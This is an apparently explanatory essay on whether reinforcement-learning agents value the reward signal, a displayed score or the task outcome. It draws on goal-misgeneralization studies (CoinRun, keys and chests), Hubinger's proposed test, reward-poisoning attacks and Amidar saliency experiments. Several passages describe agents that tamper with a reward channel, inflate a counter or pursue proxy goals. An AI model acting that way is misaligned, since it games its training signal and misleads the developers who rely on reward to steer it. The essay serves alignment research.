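# Do trained agents value the reward signal or the score they can observe?

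## Rewards, returns and what a policy can see

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot body. Other software scores what happens with a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm uses that number to adjust the agent so that it more often takes actions that led to higher reward.

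Many of the standard examples are agents that play video games with a score in the corner of the screen. One is DQN, which Google DeepMind trained separately on 49 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's usual textbook, DQN's input was the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Its reward was +1 whenever the score went up, −1 whenever it went down, and 0 otherwise. In many of these games the score is part of the picture, so when DQN shot an alien, the digits on the screen changed and the training algorithm received a +1.

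In training, shooting an alien, seeing the score rise and receiving reward nearly always happened together. An agent that ends up playing well could therefore be pursuing any of the three. Researchers can tell which only by separating them, for instance by painting a false score on the screen or giving the agent a way to raise the reward number without playing, and then observing what the agent pursues. The answer matters to developers as well as theorists, because a developer can steer an agent by offering it reward only if the agent cares about reward.

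### The basic quantities

The policy is the trained network that turns what the agent observes into actions. Usually it outputs a probability for each available action, and the program draws one action from those probabilities. An episode is one run from start to end, such as a single play of a game. The reward signal is the number r_t that the training algorithm uses at step t.

Rewards often arrive late. A chess program that earns +1 for a win and 0 for every move before it has to learn which of those moves helped. Training algorithms therefore work with the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones usually discounted:

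G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + ...

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an episode has three steps with rewards 1, 0 and 2, and γ is 0.9. Calculating backwards is easiest, starting with the last step, where the return is 2. At the middle step it is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and at the first step it is 1 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.62. The return at each step includes only rewards from that step onward, so the return at the last step excludes the reward of 1 that the agent has already collected.

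A value function gives the average return expected from a given situation if the agent follows a given policy. This can differ a good deal from the immediate reward. Sutton and Barto give the example of a small grid where the agent moves at random and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving square A earns 10 points but puts the agent near the edge, so with γ at 0.9 the value of A is only 8.8. Leaving square B earns 5 points and puts the agent in a better position, so the value of B is 5.3. "Value" here means a forecast of reward. Whether an agent has an accurate value function, or any at all, doesn't settle what it values in the everyday sense.

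### One update, step by step

The simplest way to train a policy directly is the policy gradient. Achiam (2020), in *Spinning Up Documentation*, a course that OpenAI published for newcomers, implements it in 128 lines of code. One round goes like this:

1. The program passes the current observation to the policy, draws an action from the probabilities that come back, and carries out that action in the environment.
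2. The environment returns a new observation and a reward. The observation goes to the policy for the next step. The reward goes into a list.
3. After the episode ends, the program computes returns from the list.
4. The program changes the policy's parameters, written θ, a little for each action taken:

change in θ = α × G_t × ∇ log π(a_t | o_t)

Here π(a_t | o_t) is the probability the policy gave to action a_t on observing o_t. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable, and α sets the size of the step. A large return pushes hard in that direction, and a negative one pushes the other way. (In practice the program averages over a batch of episodes before it makes the change.)

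A toy example shows how much a single update changes a policy. Suppose a policy chooses between left and right with probability 0.5 each. It has one adjustable number per action, both starting at 0, and the softmax formula converts these numbers into probabilities. The agent goes right and the return is 2. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the update raises the number for "right" to 0.1 and lowers the number for "left" to −0.1, so the probability of going right next time is about 0.55. Training consists of a very large number of these small updates.

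Achiam's first version weights every action by the total reward of the whole episode, including rewards that came before the action and so cannot be consequences of it. The effect of those earlier rewards cancels out on average, but they add noise, so the improved version counts only rewards from the action onward. A further refinement subtracts a baseline, usually the value function's forecast for that situation. If the forecast in the toy case had been 2, the return of 2 would have changed nothing and the policy would have stayed at 0.5. This doesn't fit well with the picture of reward as a treat, because with a baseline the policy changes according to the gap between the return and the forecast. The same 2 points can make an action more likely, make it less likely or leave its probability unchanged, depending on the forecast.

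In Achiam's code, the function that selects an action takes one argument, the observation. The reward is used only afterwards, as a weight in the update. Once training is over, an operator could switch off the reward calculation and the policy would play exactly as before.

Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) argues that reward selects among possible policies and is not an incentive to any of them. People tend to explain reinforcement learning by comparing it to a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. Ringer instead describes asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from the ones that do, killing the others, and repeating the process until a dog sits on command. No dog ever gets a biscuit. The analogy exaggerates a little, because gradient descent adjusts one network in small steps while a breeder discards whole animals, but it describes the role of reward correctly.

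The habit of saying that a policy seeks reward comes from standard descriptions of reinforcement learning. In the textbook diagram, an arrow marked "reward" runs from the environment to the agent, and *Part 1*, the opening chapter of OpenAI's course, describes the agent as perceiving a reward signal. Both are correct if "agent" means the whole learning system, including the training algorithm. The chapter also notes that people often say "policy" when they mean "agent", as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward." That sentence is doubtful if "policy" means only the network, even though it accurately describes the training algorithm.

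Ringer goes further and concludes that whatever goal a policy learns will obviously not be to get more reward, since the policy never sees any. This does not follow, because a network can carry information about a quantity that nobody feeds to it. DQN's reward was a simple function of the score, which in many games was visible in the pixels, and Sutton and Barto note that an agent often knows quite a bit about how its rewards are computed. Ringer also allows that training could produce a policy that works toward an internal goal closely correlated with reward. The mechanics of the update show that a policy can learn from reward without representing it, but some policies might still come to pursue reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, the essay Ringer was restating, makes the best-known case against this.

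### Designs in which something closer to reward picks the action

Some agents, including DQN, are not bare policies of this kind. DQN's network estimates the return that would follow each possible action, and DQN takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves to explore. Its choices therefore depend directly on a forecast of reward, but the reward itself affects them only through training. If someone changed the reward rule and stopped training, the estimates and the play would stay the same.

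AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, goes further because it plans. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations and gives the positions it reaches two scores. One comes from a value network, which DeepMind trained on 30 million positions to predict the winner. The other comes from quickly simulating the rest of the game and recording who wins. The program played best when it weighted the two scores equally. In a live match, AlphaGo received no reward and its networks did not change. But it still chose its moves using the training reward (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), applied to simulated games, and the value network's learned estimate of that reward.

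Reinforcement learning methods can be model-free or model-based. OpenAI's *Part 2*, the course's survey of algorithms, defines a model as a function that predicts how the environment will change and what rewards will follow. A model-based agent uses this function to compare possible futures before it acts, while a model-free agent relies on a policy or value estimates it has stored from experience.

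Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between model-based and model-free agents with a rat in a maze, where two left or right turns lead to one of four goal boxes. Turning left then right leads to a reward of 4, the best in the maze, and turning right twice leads to 3. Suppose the experimenter puts the trained rat directly into the box that held the 4, and the reward there is now 1. A model-based rat updates its record of that box, plans again, and turns right twice on its next run to get the 3. A model-free rat keeps turning left at the first fork until it has run the maze again, perhaps many times, and the smaller reward has lowered its stored estimate for that turn.

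Even a planner of this sort pursues predicted reward, which can differ from the actual reward. According to OpenAI's survey, an agent can exploit errors in a learned model, producing plans that score well in the model but badly in the world.

Some designers also give the policy its last reward as an input alongside the observation. In a game with two levers, where the better lever changes from one episode to the next, a policy that receives the last reward and has some memory can learn to stay with a lever that has just produced a reward. Ringer's point does not hold for such agents, which researchers have built and tested. But receiving the reward as an input does not show that an agent values it. The agent may be using the reward as evidence about which lever is better, much as a driver uses a fuel gauge to check how much fuel is left, usually without valuing the reading itself.

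### What it means for an agent to value something

Knowing what information reaches the network does not tell us what the agent is trying to achieve, so we have to look at its behaviour in the right circumstances. In what follows, an agent values something if it acts to bring that thing about even when someone separates it from everything that used to accompany it. For example, a policy that plays more cautiously once the displayed score passes 10,000 is reacting to the score, but it does not value the score if it also ignores an easy chance to raise it.

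The standard example is an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on CoinRun, a platform game, with a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably, but when the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, it still ran to the right-hand end. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* as a case of right outputs for the wrong reasons. Ringer finds it unsurprising, because "go to the coin" and "go right" earned identical rewards in training, so the reward could not favour either one. The test needs some care, since an agent may miss a moved coin because it cannot find its way there, which would show only a lack of skill.

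Psychologists ran the same kind of test on animals decades earlier. Sutton and Barto describe an experiment by Adams and Dickinson (1981), who trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then took the lever away, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. The next day they put the lever back, but pressing it delivered nothing. The injected rats pressed less than the others from the start, although pressing had never made them sick. Most researchers take this to mean that the rats had been pressing to get the pellets and no longer wanted to once the pellets had become unpleasant, though some psychologists dispute that reading.

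Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. After the pellets were made unpleasant, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed much less, while rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as before. Both groups had learned to press the same lever for the same pellets, and someone watching the training sessions could not have told which rats were pressing to get the pellets and which were pressing out of habit. The result of training can therefore depend on how much there was, as well as on what it rewarded.

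None of this requires a claim about feelings. Adams and Dickinson drew their conclusion from counts of lever presses, and the definition works the same way for a network with no inner life. Achiam writes that an agent which gets what it expected should "feel" neutral, but the quotation marks are in the original, and the sentence explains why subtracting a baseline makes sense.

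## Telling apart the signal, the display, the total and the future return

With the rats, psychologists had two explanations to separate: the animals pressed the lever to get pellets, or they pressed it out of habit. A network trained on a game leaves more explanations open. Suppose an agent moves through a maze picking up gems worth different numbers of points. Each gem pays a reward equal to its points, and a counter in the corner of the screen adds the points up. An agent that plays this game well might value any of six things:

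- The task outcome is what the designer wanted, here the points' worth of gems that the agent really picks up.
- The reward signal is the number r_t, which here equals the gem's points on a step when the agent picks one up, and 0 on every other step.
- The reward channel is the machinery that produces and carries that number: the code that detects a pick-up, the list where the program stores rewards, and the connection to the training algorithm.
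- The displayed score is the counter, which reaches the agent as pixels. Separate code draws it, so a researcher can change it without touching the reward.
- The running total is the sum of the rewards already received in the episode, C_t = r_0 + r_1 + ... + r_(t−1).
- The future return is G_t, the return from the current step onward.

The task outcome and the reward signal match as long as the code that detects gems works and nobody interferes with it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) likewise distinguishes intended rewards, which encourage the task the designer had in mind, from observed rewards, which the agent receives.

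An agent is unlikely to value the reward channel for its own sake, because the channel is a process and not a quantity. But an agent that values the reward signal has a reason to interfere with the channel, because the channel produces the signal. Such an agent might care only about the reward for its current action, and some researchers treat this case separately. More often, people assume that it cares about all the reward still to come, which is the same as valuing future return.

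### Why past reward usually makes no difference

Suppose the agent has 7 points and can finish the episode by earning either 2 more or 3 more. An agent that values future return compares 2 with 3. An agent that values its final total compares 9 with 10. Both take the 3 points, since adding 7 to each side of a comparison cannot reverse it. The same holds when outcomes are uncertain, provided the agent goes by averages and does not discount:

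max E[C_t + G_t] = C_t + max E[G_t]

Here E is the average over what might happen, and the maximum is over the policies the agent could follow from now on. C_t moves outside the maximum because no choice can change what the agent has already earned. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) write the standard problem of reinforcement learning in this form in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. Their version includes a constant for the points an agent starts with, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

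Standard planning algorithms count only future rewards. In the pseudo-code of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the ordinary agent follows the policy with the highest expected return. Including past rewards would change every policy's value by the same amount, so the agent would make the same choices. Often, then, nothing in an agent's behaviour could settle whether it wants a high final total or a high future return.

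Discounting can make the two come apart. With γ at 0.9, 3 points that arrive five steps from now are worth 3 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.77. A return maximizer that has to choose between those 3 points and 2 points at once takes the 2, while an agent that wants the highest undiscounted total waits for the 3. (If the agent instead discounts everything from the start of the episode, the past is again a constant, and the future return is multiplied by γ^t for every option alike, so the ranking does not change.)

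### One counter and four choices

Changing the record of an agent's past points doesn't change how many it earned. Suppose the counter correctly reads 7 and the agent has one move left, so discounting doesn't matter. Option A earns 2 points. Option B resets the counter to 0 and then earns 3 points.

Option B has the higher future return (3 versus 2) and the higher true total (10 versus 9). But the displayed score ends at 9 under option A and at 3 under option B, so an agent that values the displayed score takes option A and receives one point less reward.

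In a second choice, the counter works normally and the agent can take either 2.5 points for certain or an even chance of 4 or 0. The gamble is worth 2 points on average, so an agent that maximizes return takes the sure 2.5. An agent that only wants a total of at least 10 gambles, because the sure option would leave it at 9.5, while the gamble takes it to 11 half the time.

Two tests, each with a lever, distinguish the remaining candidates. In the first, the agent can either pull a lever that adds 5 to the counter but gives no reward, or earn 3 points in the ordinary way. In the second, it can either pull a lever that sends a reward of 4 through the reward channel to the training algorithm, or pick up a gem worth 2. Pulling the second lever leaves the counter at 7, because the counter tallies gems and the agent has picked up nothing.

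| What the agent values | 2 points, or a counter reset and 3 points | A sure 2.5, or an even chance of 4 or 0 | 3 points, or 5 added to the counter | A gem worth 2, or a reward of 4 with no gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gems collected (the task outcome) | 3 points | Sure 2.5 | 3 points | Gem |
| Future return | 3 points | Sure 2.5 | 3 points | Reward of 4 |
| The highest possible final total | 3 points | Sure 2.5 | 3 points | Reward of 4 |
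| A final total of at least 10 | 3 points | Gamble | 3 points | Reward of 4 |
| The final displayed score | 2 points | Sure 2.5 | Counter lever | Gem |

Only the test with the lever on the reward channel distinguishes an agent that values gems from one that values reward. An agent that values the display behaves like one that values gems in this test, because the counter changes only when the agent picks up a gem. A researcher who ran only this test could mistake an agent that values the display for one that values gems.

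### Changing the total and keeping the choice

Taking the gamble does not prove that an agent has a target. It might simply like risk. Economists often describe attitudes to risk with exponential utility, which gives an uncertain payoff X the value

U(X) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)]

where a positive λ means a taste for risk and a negative λ means caution. With λ at 1, the even chance of 4 or 0 is worth about 3.3, so this agent also prefers it to a sure 2.5.

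Changing the running total tells the two apart. Suppose the agent has 7.5 points when it faces the same gamble. The sure 2.5 now brings it to exactly 10, so the agent with a target stops gambling. The agent with exponential utility keeps gambling, because adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to U and doesn't change its preference.

In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) define a translation property, which holds if adding the same amount to every outcome never reverses an agent's preference between two spreads of outcomes. An agent with this property can choose its next action without knowing how much reward it has already collected. They proved that, without discounting, the average and the exponential utilities are the only continuous expected-utility goals with this property. Any other such goal will, in some situation,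 make the agent's choice depend on the points it already has. Researchers testing whether an agent values its total can therefore vary the amount already earned and check whether the agent's choices change.

Ávila Pires and colleagues built an agent of this kind called DηN, a modified DQN that receives a running total as an input alongside the screen. They trained it on Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, where each point won or lost is worth +1 or −1. Its goal was to finish a 25-second episode with a discounted total as close as possible to a chosen target. With a target of 2, the trained agent averaged 1.90. With a target of −2, the same network averaged −2.06, which it could do only by letting its opponent score. Someone who watched only those games would probably have concluded that it was bad at Pong. With a target of 4, it fell well short, averaging 2.26.

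To get these results, the researchers had to relabel the recorded play with many different running totals, probably because the totals late in an episode were otherwise too similar for the network to learn how to use them. An ordinary agent gets no such training, so even if it can see its total, it may never have had a reason to treat 7 points differently from 7.5.

### Hubinger's proposal

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) proposes a direct test of whether an agent comes to pursue a reward number that it can see. The researcher trains an agent whose observations include its reward from the previous step. After training, the researcher changes the number shown but not the true reward, then measures how much the agent keeps earning the original reward and how much it switches to raising the altered number. Hubinger recommends a network with memory, so that the agent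 can track its return over several steps.

The proposal includes two comparison agents. One never sees its reward and serves as a baseline. The other sees the reward for each available action before it acts. It can play reasonably well by picking the action with the highest number, so it would presumably be the most likely to follow false numbers. Hubinger also suggests adding noise to the shown reward or replacing it with a function of the reward, such as the output of a randomly initialized neural network.

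In a comment under the proposal, Hubinger predicts how the agent would behave under two hypotheses, internalization and modeling. If training has built the goal into the network itself (internalization), the agent should either keep earning the old reward or do badly on both rewards. If the agent pursues whatever the number in its observations indicates (modeling), it should do badly on the old reward and well on the new one.

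In the maze, a researcher might show the agent −1 after every gem and +1 after every bump into a wall, but keep rewarding gems as before. An agent with an internalized goal would keep collecting gems, whereas one that pursued the displayed number would start bumping into walls.

The second result would not explain why the agent follows the number. Hubinger distinguishes a system whose objective refers to the modelled quantity from one that pursues the quantity only to get through training with some other goal unchanged. Either system could bump into walls in this experiment.

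Nobody appears to have published a run of the test as Hubinger specified it. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) describes the most similar experiment. It used the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a network that chooses each action by reading a record of its own recent actions and rewards, without changing its parameters. The agent made 500 pulls in total, choosing each time among five levers with different average payoffs. On average, an attacker changed the reward the agent saw on two of every five pulls.

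The researchers scored the agent by its regret, the amount of true reward it lost by not always pulling the best lever. Pulling levers at random would give a regret of about 167. With honest rewards the agent's regret was 11.5. It rose to 37.2 when each lever had a random false bonus or penalty attached, and to 59.4 when an attacker was trained to mislead this particular agent. So altering the visible reward after training substantially changes how such an agent behaves.

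This doesn't show that the agent valued the number. It was trained by imitation on records of pulls and payoffs from many sets of levers, and it learned to name the lever that was actually best in each set. A high number in the record was evidence about which lever to name. Sasnauskas and colleagues then trained a version on falsified records, with the actual best lever still as the right answer. Its regret was 24.2 under its own attacker, compared with 13.0 with unaltered rewards. It had learned to find the best lever from numbers that were often false, which would be surprising if it wanted the numbers themselves to be high.

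The same ambiguity would affect Hubinger's test. If gems always give reward in training, an agent can play well without looking at the displayed reward, and the network may learn to ignore that input. The test would then find that the agent sticks to the old reward, but this may be because it never needed the displayed number. If instead the valuable colour of gem changes from episode to episode, the agent has to read its rewards to find out which colour to collect. It will then follow false numbers for a while whether it values them or merely believes them, so both explanations predict Hubinger's modeling result.

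A better test would let the agent get a high number on its display without what that number used to indicate. Suppose a switch fixes the displayed reward at its maximum for the rest of the episode and stops all gems from giving any actual reward. An agent that values a high displayed number should flip the switch, while an agent that uses the number to find valuable gems should leave it alone, because flipping it makes the number uninformative and the gems worthless.

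### Using a number without valuing it

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally distinguishes responding to something from having a reason to influence it. The paper represents a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, one node for the decision and others for the agent's utility. A policy responds to a variable X if, in at least one situation, changing X would change the decision. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. An instrumental control incentive instead concerns whether the agent can influence its utility through X.

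One of their examples is a program that predicts applicants' university grades. It uses an applicant's high school, because schools differ in quality, but it cannot change which school anyone attended. It can even respond to race, which it never observes, if race affects which school a person attends. Their other example is a program that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts a user sees can change their opinions, which affect later clicks, so the program may gain by changing the user as well as by adapting to them.

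*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives a test for the second kind of incentive. The test sets X to the value it would have if the agent made some decision d, but leaves the agent's actual decision unchanged. If this changes the agent's utility, then to a first approximation the agent can benefit from controlling X.

Let d be pulling the lever that adds 5 to the counter. Suppose the counter goes from 7 to 12 but the agent's behavior doesn't change. A return maximizer is no better off, so it has no reason to control the counter. If the agent values the displayed score, its utility rises by 5.

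The agent that wants a total of at least 10 can base its choices on the display even though it values only the true total. Suppose it has no memory of its rewards and has to read its total from the counter. It has 7 points and is about to gamble. If a researcher changes the counter to show 7.5, the agent takes the sure 2.5 instead, believing this brings its total to 10, and ends at 9.5. But if it could pull a lever that added 5 to the display and earned nothing, it would refuse, because its true total would still be 7.

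Some researchers have changed the score shown on the screen in the Atari game Amidar. If an agent plays differently after such a change, this shows only that the agent uses the score.

A trained agent can use a display heavily even when its reward does not depend on it. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied agents trained on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game in which the character runs from left to right, and rewarded them for moving right. Maps of the pixels that most affected the agent's choices highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner. When the researchers trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, it still reached a reward of 5,000, the threshold they had set for ending training.

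The likely reason is that the training levels unfolded in much the same way each time, so the agent could use the reading in the corner to work out roughly how far it had got and what to do next. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The agents had been relying on the display as a cue, and it was a poor one on new levels. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they were trying to raise the displayed score. A heat map that highlights the score is therefore weak evidence that an agent values it, since the agent may only be using it as a cue.

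### Confusion, and how an agent learns about a lever

All these tests put an agent in situations it never met in training, where a network can behave strangely for reasons unrelated to its goals. A counter that suddenly drops to 0 may disrupt the network's calculations much as static on the screen would. This is a problem for Hubinger's predictions, because doing badly on both the old reward and the new one is consistent with either internalization or confusion.

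If the maze agent competently pursues false rewards, taking short routes to the nearest wall and bumping into it repeatedly, its behaviour is much harder to explain as a breakdown. A researcher can also undo the alteration to see whether the behaviour reverses, or disturb another part of the screen equally to see whether play suffers as much. With language models, a researcher can rename the number. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model acted on a hint about its "reward" or "score" but not when the same field had a name such as "cost" or "loss".

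An agent also has to know what a lever does before its choice can be evidence of its values. If it learns this by trial and error while the training algorithm is running, each pull of the lever on the reward channel produces a large reward, and the resulting update makes another pull more likely. After enough updates, the agent pulls the lever regardless of what it valued at the start. If the researcher switches training off, a policy without memory cannot learn what the lever does, so its failure to pull is not evidence of what it values. Adams and Dickinson avoided this problem by removing the lever from the cage while the rats learned that the pellets made them ill. The nearest equivalent for a trained network is to use an agent that can learn within an episode, or one that plans with a model of its environment, and let it discover what the lever does while its parameters stay fixed.

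## What game-playing agents do with a score on the screen

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) wanted to know how far people can trust saliency maps, the heat maps that mark which parts of the screen most affect a network's output. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on such maps, only three of which came with a supporting experiment. They then ran their own experiments, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2020. They changed the score in Amidar as part of this work on saliency maps, not to find out what their agent valued.

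### False scores in Amidar

In Amidar, a small yellow figure has to cover a network of passages without running into enemies. Atrey and colleagues trained their agent for 40 million iterations with A2C, a policy-gradient method in which one network chooses the actions and predicts the return. The saliency maps nearly always highlighted the yellow figure, and they often highlighted the displayed score just as strongly.

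Atrey and colleagues offered two explanations. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward. Or, because Amidar unfolds in the same way each time, it might be using the score to look up its next move in a memorized route, as if it had learned to turn left at 47 points. They designed their experiment around the route explanation. With ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets a researcher set the game's internal variables, they changed the score in four ways:

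- Intermittent reset: every 5 to 20 steps, the score dropped to 0.
- Random: every 5 to 20 steps, the score jumped to a random number between 1 and 200.
- Fixed: the score stayed at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- Decremented: the score started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 points at every step.

They followed the first 1,000 steps of play and averaged over 50 samples. If the agent died early, they carried its last reward total forward and counted the saliency as zero.

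All four changes altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The harm was clearest with the resets and the random numbers, where the digits changed out of order. But the saliency on the score stayed close to its normal pattern whatever the digits were. For one type of map, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* treats only one of the four correlations as statistically significant in its main text but lists three as significant in its appendix table, and all four are weak. The maps alone would not have shown which false scores would get the agent killed.

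The early deaths fit the route explanation. If the agent uses the score to look up its next move, a false score gives it a move meant for another point in the game, and it may walk into an enemy. But a frozen score or a countdown would also give it the wrong moves, and these seem to have done less harm than the jumps. Confusion at an unfamiliar score explains that pattern at least as well, since the score never fell to 0 in the middle of a game during training.

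The other explanation, that the agent associated a rising score with reward, doesn't establish what the agent valued. The network also has to forecast the return, and the score helps with this because it shows how far the game has progressed. Mott and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their own Atari agents' attention to the score, in a passage that Atrey and colleagues quote.

The experiment could not show that the agent valued the score, because the agent could never raise the displayed score without earning reward. To test whether the agent had memorized a route or was confused, a researcher could set the display to the number that normally appears 200 steps later. An agent with a memorized route should then make the moves that belong to that later point, while a confused agent should make scattered mistakes. To test whether the agent values the display, the researcher could build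 the maze's counter lever into Amidar, as a passage that raises the score by 100 but gives no reward. This second test would require an agent with memory, which the one in the experiment lacked. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method is poorly suited to agents with memory, because such agents can memorize a change that the researcher repeats, but that ability would be useful in a test of what the agent values.

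### Hint pixels

In Amidar, nobody knew in advance what the agent was using the score for. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by adding a cue whose meaning they knew. They took a strong agent for each of three games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders) and added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of every frame. Their brightness encoded the strong agent's most probable action. The researchers then trained new agents to predict the strong agent's actions. A control group of agents saw random values in the same pixels.

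After 3 million frames, both groups played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps distinguished them, because the agents with real hints concentrated on the hint pixels. Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of a Breakout agent from each group and asked which had the more robust strategy. From the videos alone, 48% chose the agent that relied on hints and 36% chose the control. When the videos included saliency maps, 26% chose the agent that relied on hints and 58% chose the control.

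These agents presumably would have played badly if someone had switched the hints, though Greydanus and colleagues report no such test. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that the agents wanted the pixels to light up in a particular way. The agents used the pixels to choose which button to press, and a network can use a score in the same way.

A network trained to predict rewards can also use the score as a shortcut. Developers use such networks to supply a reward signal when they cannot write one as a formula. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict the reward from the screen image. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the network relied mostly on the score display. Any change in the digits was enough to indicate a point, so the network did not need to read them. In Breakout, the display updates one step after the reward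 arrives, so the network relied on the ball instead. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier.

If a developer trained an agent on the Seaquest network's output, the displayed score would be part of the reward channel. Changing the digits would then change the reward signal, so the two would be hard to separate in a test.

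### Coins, keys and chests

An agent can also learn to pursue something in the game world that usually goes along with reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. In training, the only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which stood next to the end wall. In the test levels, the coin was at a random place the agent could reach, but the agent kept running to the right.

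In those levels the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, and the coin had some influence on its behavior. It missed the coin less often than the researchers calculated an agent would if the coin were invisible. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports a replication in which scattering the coins over only the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

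Langosco and colleagues then tested the critic, the part of the network that forecasts the return, on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The forecast was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The forecast was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. If the policy had been steering toward the highest return its network predicted, the agent should have stopped before the wall or turned back.

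This is some of the most direct evidence that a policy's behavior can diverge from the reward forecast in the same network. The critic had learned to expect reward at the wall, and the policy had learned to go right, which led to the wall in training. The critic's forecast shaped the policy during training but did not help choose its actions afterwards.

The keys-and-chests experiment is closer to the case of a visible counter. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. It earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still made a detour to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although this only delayed its reward.

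A later paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), calls a level "distinguishing" if the intended goal and the substitute goal require different behaviour there. By its rough classification, levels with 10 keys and 3 chests mostly distinguish an agent that wants only chests from one that also wants keys for their own sake, while levels with 3 keys and 10 chests mostly do not.

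The maze screen also had an inventory in the top right-hand corner, with a picture of each key the agent carried. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures while a chest remained unopened. The network had probably learned to move toward anything that looked like a key, without distinguishing keys in the maze from pictures of them. It is less likely that the agent wanted a fuller inventory, because those keys were already in it and walking toward their pictures would have added nothing.

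### Networks that receive their own rewards

None of these agents received its reward as an input, but the agent in *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) does. It is a network with memory, designed to adapt quickly to new tasks. At each step it receives the observation, its last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode, and it keeps its memory across episodes of the same task. An ordinary training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters slowly, over many tasks. On a new task the parameters can stay fixed, because the network adapts through its memory.

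*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training that updates the agent's parameters only once after each block of several episodes on one task, with the reward over the whole block as the objective. The agent therefore gains by using the early episodes to find out which task it faces, such as which of two levers is better.

Such an agent, if given false rewards, would probably record them as facts about the task and settle on the wrong lever. No published study seems to have tested this on RL² itself. In the closest experiment, by Sasnauskas and colleagues, a relative of RL² chose among five levers and lost about five times as much reward when an attacker falsified some of the numbers it saw.

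The same experiment also tested Thompson sampling, a much simpler method that dates from 1933. It estimates each lever's payoff and the uncertainty of that estimate, draws a plausible payoff for each lever, and pulls the lever with the highest draw. With accurate rewards, its regret was 8.7, slightly better than the network's. When each faced an attacker trained against it, Thompson sampling did much worse than the network, with a regret of 94.3. Thompson sampling is a short statistical procedure, so its vulnerability shows that a system can be misled by false rewards without wanting high ones.

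The network was also vulnerable in a task with movement. In a small room, the agent could see only its own position and had to find which of two squares gave 2 points per step and which gave 1. Over a 200-step episode, the network averaged 307 points when the rewards it saw were accurate, and 144 when an attacker could raise or lower them by 1 on two of every five steps. It would have scored more by walking to the 1-point square and staying there. When the rewards were falsified at random instead, it scored 266.

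### Policies that take a target return

A return-conditioned policy is given the return it should get from now on, rather than the reward it has already received, as in RL². The best-known example is Decision Transformer, from 2021. Researchers train it on recordings of both good and bad play. For each step in a recording, they compute the return that followed, and the network learns to predict the action from that return and the recent observations. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces the idea to 2019 work on "upside-down reinforcement learning".

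To use the policy, an operator enters the return that they want. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the procedure, the policy picks an action, the program observes the reward, and it subtracts this from the target before the next step:

new target = old target − reward received

Suppose the operator asks for 10 points and the first action earns 3, so the target becomes 7. If a faulty counter reports 8 instead, the target drops to 2, and the policy chooses actions that led to about 2 more points in its recordings. An inflated reward therefore makes the policy aim lower. If the counter reports 0, the target stays at 10 and the policy keeps aiming for more than it needs, perhaps for more than any recording contains.

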